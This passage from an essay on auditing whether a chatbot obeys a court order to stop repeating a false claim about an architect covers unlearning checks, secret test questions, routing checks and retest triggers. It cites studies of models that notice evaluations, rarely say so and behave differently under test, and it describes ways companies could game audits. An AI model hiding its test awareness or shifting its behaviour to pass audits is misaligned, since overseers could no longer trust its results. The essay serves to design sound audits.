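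A visible gap is a problem because it reveals the deletion to outsiders. If a chatbot writes gibberish about one architect but writes normally about all the others, a stranger can infer that the company once held data about that person and that somebody demanded its removal. This hardly matters to Venn, whose order is public, but it could matter a great deal to someone who asked a company to delete a medical record.

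Tiwary and colleagues therefore separate what the auditor sees from what users see. In the first step, GapWiden, the company trains the unlearned model further until the gap for the deleted data is about 6, while keeping the gap for other data near zero. This step is needed only if the unlearning method leaves too weak a signal. In the second step, GapVeil, the original model drafts each answer. If the draft's gap is above a threshold, the system rejects the draft and has the original model write another without the rejected draft's content words. The unlearned model is used only to identify what to block, so users never receive text from it.

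The researchers tested this with eleven unlearning methods and Llama models of up to 8 billion weights. Their measure of the signal was the probability that a randomly chosen deleted text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, with 10 percent of the data to forget, that probability rose from 94 to 99.7 percent on average for the 8-billion-weight model. The score for retained knowledge rose from 0.63 to 0.96 because the undamaged original model was writing the answers.

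On the BBC articles in MUSE, the signal rose from 85 to 99 percent, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The articles to be forgotten share many names and phrases with the articles to be kept, so the system also blocked correct answers. That would be a problem for Venn, because a true report of the trial shares most of its words with the false claim.

The hiding was also incomplete. In a test with a smaller model, an outsider shown one answer about deleted data and one ordinary answer could still tell them apart 61 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The figure had been 87 percent with the worst methods, but it was already about 60 percent with the best.

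The design has a more basic flaw for an erasure order, because the original model, with everything it learned from the deleted data, stays in use behind what amounts to an output filter. The company can also manufacture the signal easily, because GapWiden trains the model directly on the quantity the auditor will measure. A large gap shows that the company has made a text improbable in one of its two models, which it could also do by crude suppression.

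The auditor has to trust that the company supplied the original weights, computed the gap correctly, and runs the filter for every user. The weights must also stay secret. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained them could use the gap to extract the data a person wanted deleted, so the method is unsuitable for models anyone can download.

An auditor with access to the model from before and after unlearning can run a test the company didn't design. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple probes on the internal activity of both versions of a Llama model. The probes could still identify the texts the model was supposed to have forgotten, even where tests of its answers suggested it had forgotten them. The researchers then estimated how much of this information the two versions share. Their estimate is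 a minimum, so a high value is a clear warning, but a low one doesn't prove the data is gone. Training such probes takes many forgotten texts, so they suit a large erasure request better than Venn's order.

### Announce the number of tests, keep the questions

In the game, the auditor announces only the number of inspections. The argument for announcing that number doesn't support giving the company the questions. Advance knowledge of the questions weakened both xAI's replay and China's test.

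The auditor should also keep the test dates secret. Suppose the auditor runs four tests a year and the company uses a strict filter on only half the days. If the company knows the dates, it can turn the filter on for those days and pass all four tests. If the auditor picks the dates at random and keeps them secret, the chance that all four fall on days when the filter is on is only 1 in 16.

Held-back questions can show whether a repair extends beyond the questions the company has seen. The auditor writes 800 questions, splits them at random, and gives the company one half after the first test. Suppose that after the repair the disclosed half produces no violations and the held-back half produces 12. If the repair worked equally well on both halves, the chance that all 12 would come from the held-back half would be one in 4,096, so the company has evidently fixed the questions it was shown.

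The company logs every question sent to the public chatbot, so a test question stays secret only until someone asks it, and each retest needs new questions. For the random sample, the auditor can draw them from logs written since the last test. The company can read those logs but doesn't know which 4,345 questions the auditor will draw, so it has to prepare for every question in them, which is close to what the order requires.

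The company needs protection against an auditor who picks the questions after seeing the answers. Before the test, the auditor can give the court a sealed list of the questions or publish the list's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, the company receives the questions and answers so that it can contest the grading.

Secret questions don't help if the company recognises the person asking. It could route a known auditor's account to a stricter filter, so at least part of the test should run through ordinary accounts, both free and paid. Thousands of questions about one architect from one account would stand out. The 4,778 questions in Venn's plan, spread over 80 accounts and a month, come to about two per account per day, among some 6,700 daily answers about her. The auditor can also send the same kinds of questions through an account the company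 knows about. A violation rate of 1 percent there and 10 percent in the ordinary accounts would be strong evidence of special treatment. The court should expressly permit these accounts, because a company's terms of use may forbid them.

The auditor can also use ordinary accounts to check whether the logs the company hands over are complete. If the auditor holds 59 test conversations and all of them appear in the logs, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such conversations are missing.

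### Proof that users get the tested version

An auditor who tests a copy of the model on the company's premises needs to know that the public chatbot runs on an identical copy. The company can record a hash of the weights, the standing instructions, the filter and the search settings, which lets the auditor detect any later change to those files. But the hash doesn't show which files the public servers have loaded. Some chips can sign a statement of the software they are running, which would help if the company used them for every request.

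Without such chips, the auditor can compare how often the recorded copy and the public chatbot violate the order, since answers vary too much to match word for word. If the recorded copy produces no violations in 400 answers and the public chatbot produces 12, users are getting a different version. Equal rates are weaker evidence of a match, because two different versions can both obey the order. The auditor should therefore also compare how often each refuses and how each answers ordinary questions about Venn.

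A company may fail this check without bad intentions, for example because it is trying out a new model on a tenth of its users or sending short questions to a cheaper model. The report should then give a separate result for each version, or at least the share of users who get the tested version.

### When a result expires

A new model may have learned the claim again or be more likely to invent it. Changing a line in the standing instructions can undo a repair that depended on the old wording, and a new web page can also bring the claim back.

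The parties can agree on events that trigger a retest. The table is a proposal for Venn's case, using the two samples from the sampling plan.

| Event | Who has to report it | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, further training, or heavier rounding of the weights | Company, before release | Full plan, 4,778 answers |
| Change to the filter, standing instructions or search tool | Company, on the same day | 433 questions about a conviction, then the full plan if any answer is a violation |
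| New web page that makes the claim, or a sudden rise in questions about Venn | Either side | 433 questions with web search switched on, including questions about the news |
| A user's credible report of a violation | Venn's lawyer | The same question 300 times, and 300 rewordings |
| Three months without any of these | Nobody | 433 questions on a random date |

Grading 433 answers takes about 14 hours, compared with 160 hours for the full plan. A company that changes its instructions every day would hardly have time for a retest after each change. It could test every change automatically and send the results to the auditor, who would repeat a few of the tests at random. The company should also keep a dated list of changes. If a violation turns up in May, the auditor can use the list to tell which earlier results still apply.

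### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently under test even if the company does nothing to cause it, because the model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

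A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then behave as it would have anyway, so this doesn't mean that 96 percent of test results are wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure closer to what an auditor needs. In 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge connected signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the size or direction of the effect.

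An experiment at OpenAI suggests that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so a model that notices a test doesn't necessarily look better in it.

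These studies mostly concern agents, which carry out long tasks and encounter warnings or restrictions along the way. A model has almost no way to tell that "Who is Clara Venn?" is a test if the auditor takes the question from a log and asks it in a new conversation. The model is more likely to recognize a test if the auditor uses elaborate red-team prompts or asks 50 questions about her conviction in one conversation. The auditor should never write that the test is about a court order, except to measure the effect of saying so. To do that, the auditor can add such a sentence to a random half of some extra questions and compare the violation rates of the two halves.

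An auditor can't rely solely on the model to mention that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites figures showing that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

### How much access is enough

Test awareness is one reason some evaluators want to see more than a model's answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that some serious risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider who receives the finished model shortly before release can't see the earlier internal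 use or the procedures.

Present arrangements can be much narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the research organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions stayed the same. The reviewers expect different terms in future. They disclosed the terms of this review, so readers could judge it as an outside opinion on the company's account of itself.

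Companies have good reasons to limit an auditor's access. They can't recall stolen weights, and an outsider who knows a filter's exact rules can write around them. Logs contain private conversations, competitors would want to see the standing instructions, and inspections take up engineers' time. But most of these reasons weigh against giving an auditor copies, not against an inspection on the company's premises.

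Much of Apollo's argument doesn't apply to Venn's order. Her reputation suffers from what the public chatbot tells people, and an outsider can sample that directly. But outside access isn't enough to establish whether the company treats test accounts differently, which version each user gets, or what happens when the filter fails.

A court could therefore begin with outside tests and appoint an expert for the questions those tests leave open. The expert would see the list of changes, the filter and the routing rules, and could run the model with the filter switched off. The company could ask the court to keep trade secrets out of the published report, but it should have no veto over the findings.
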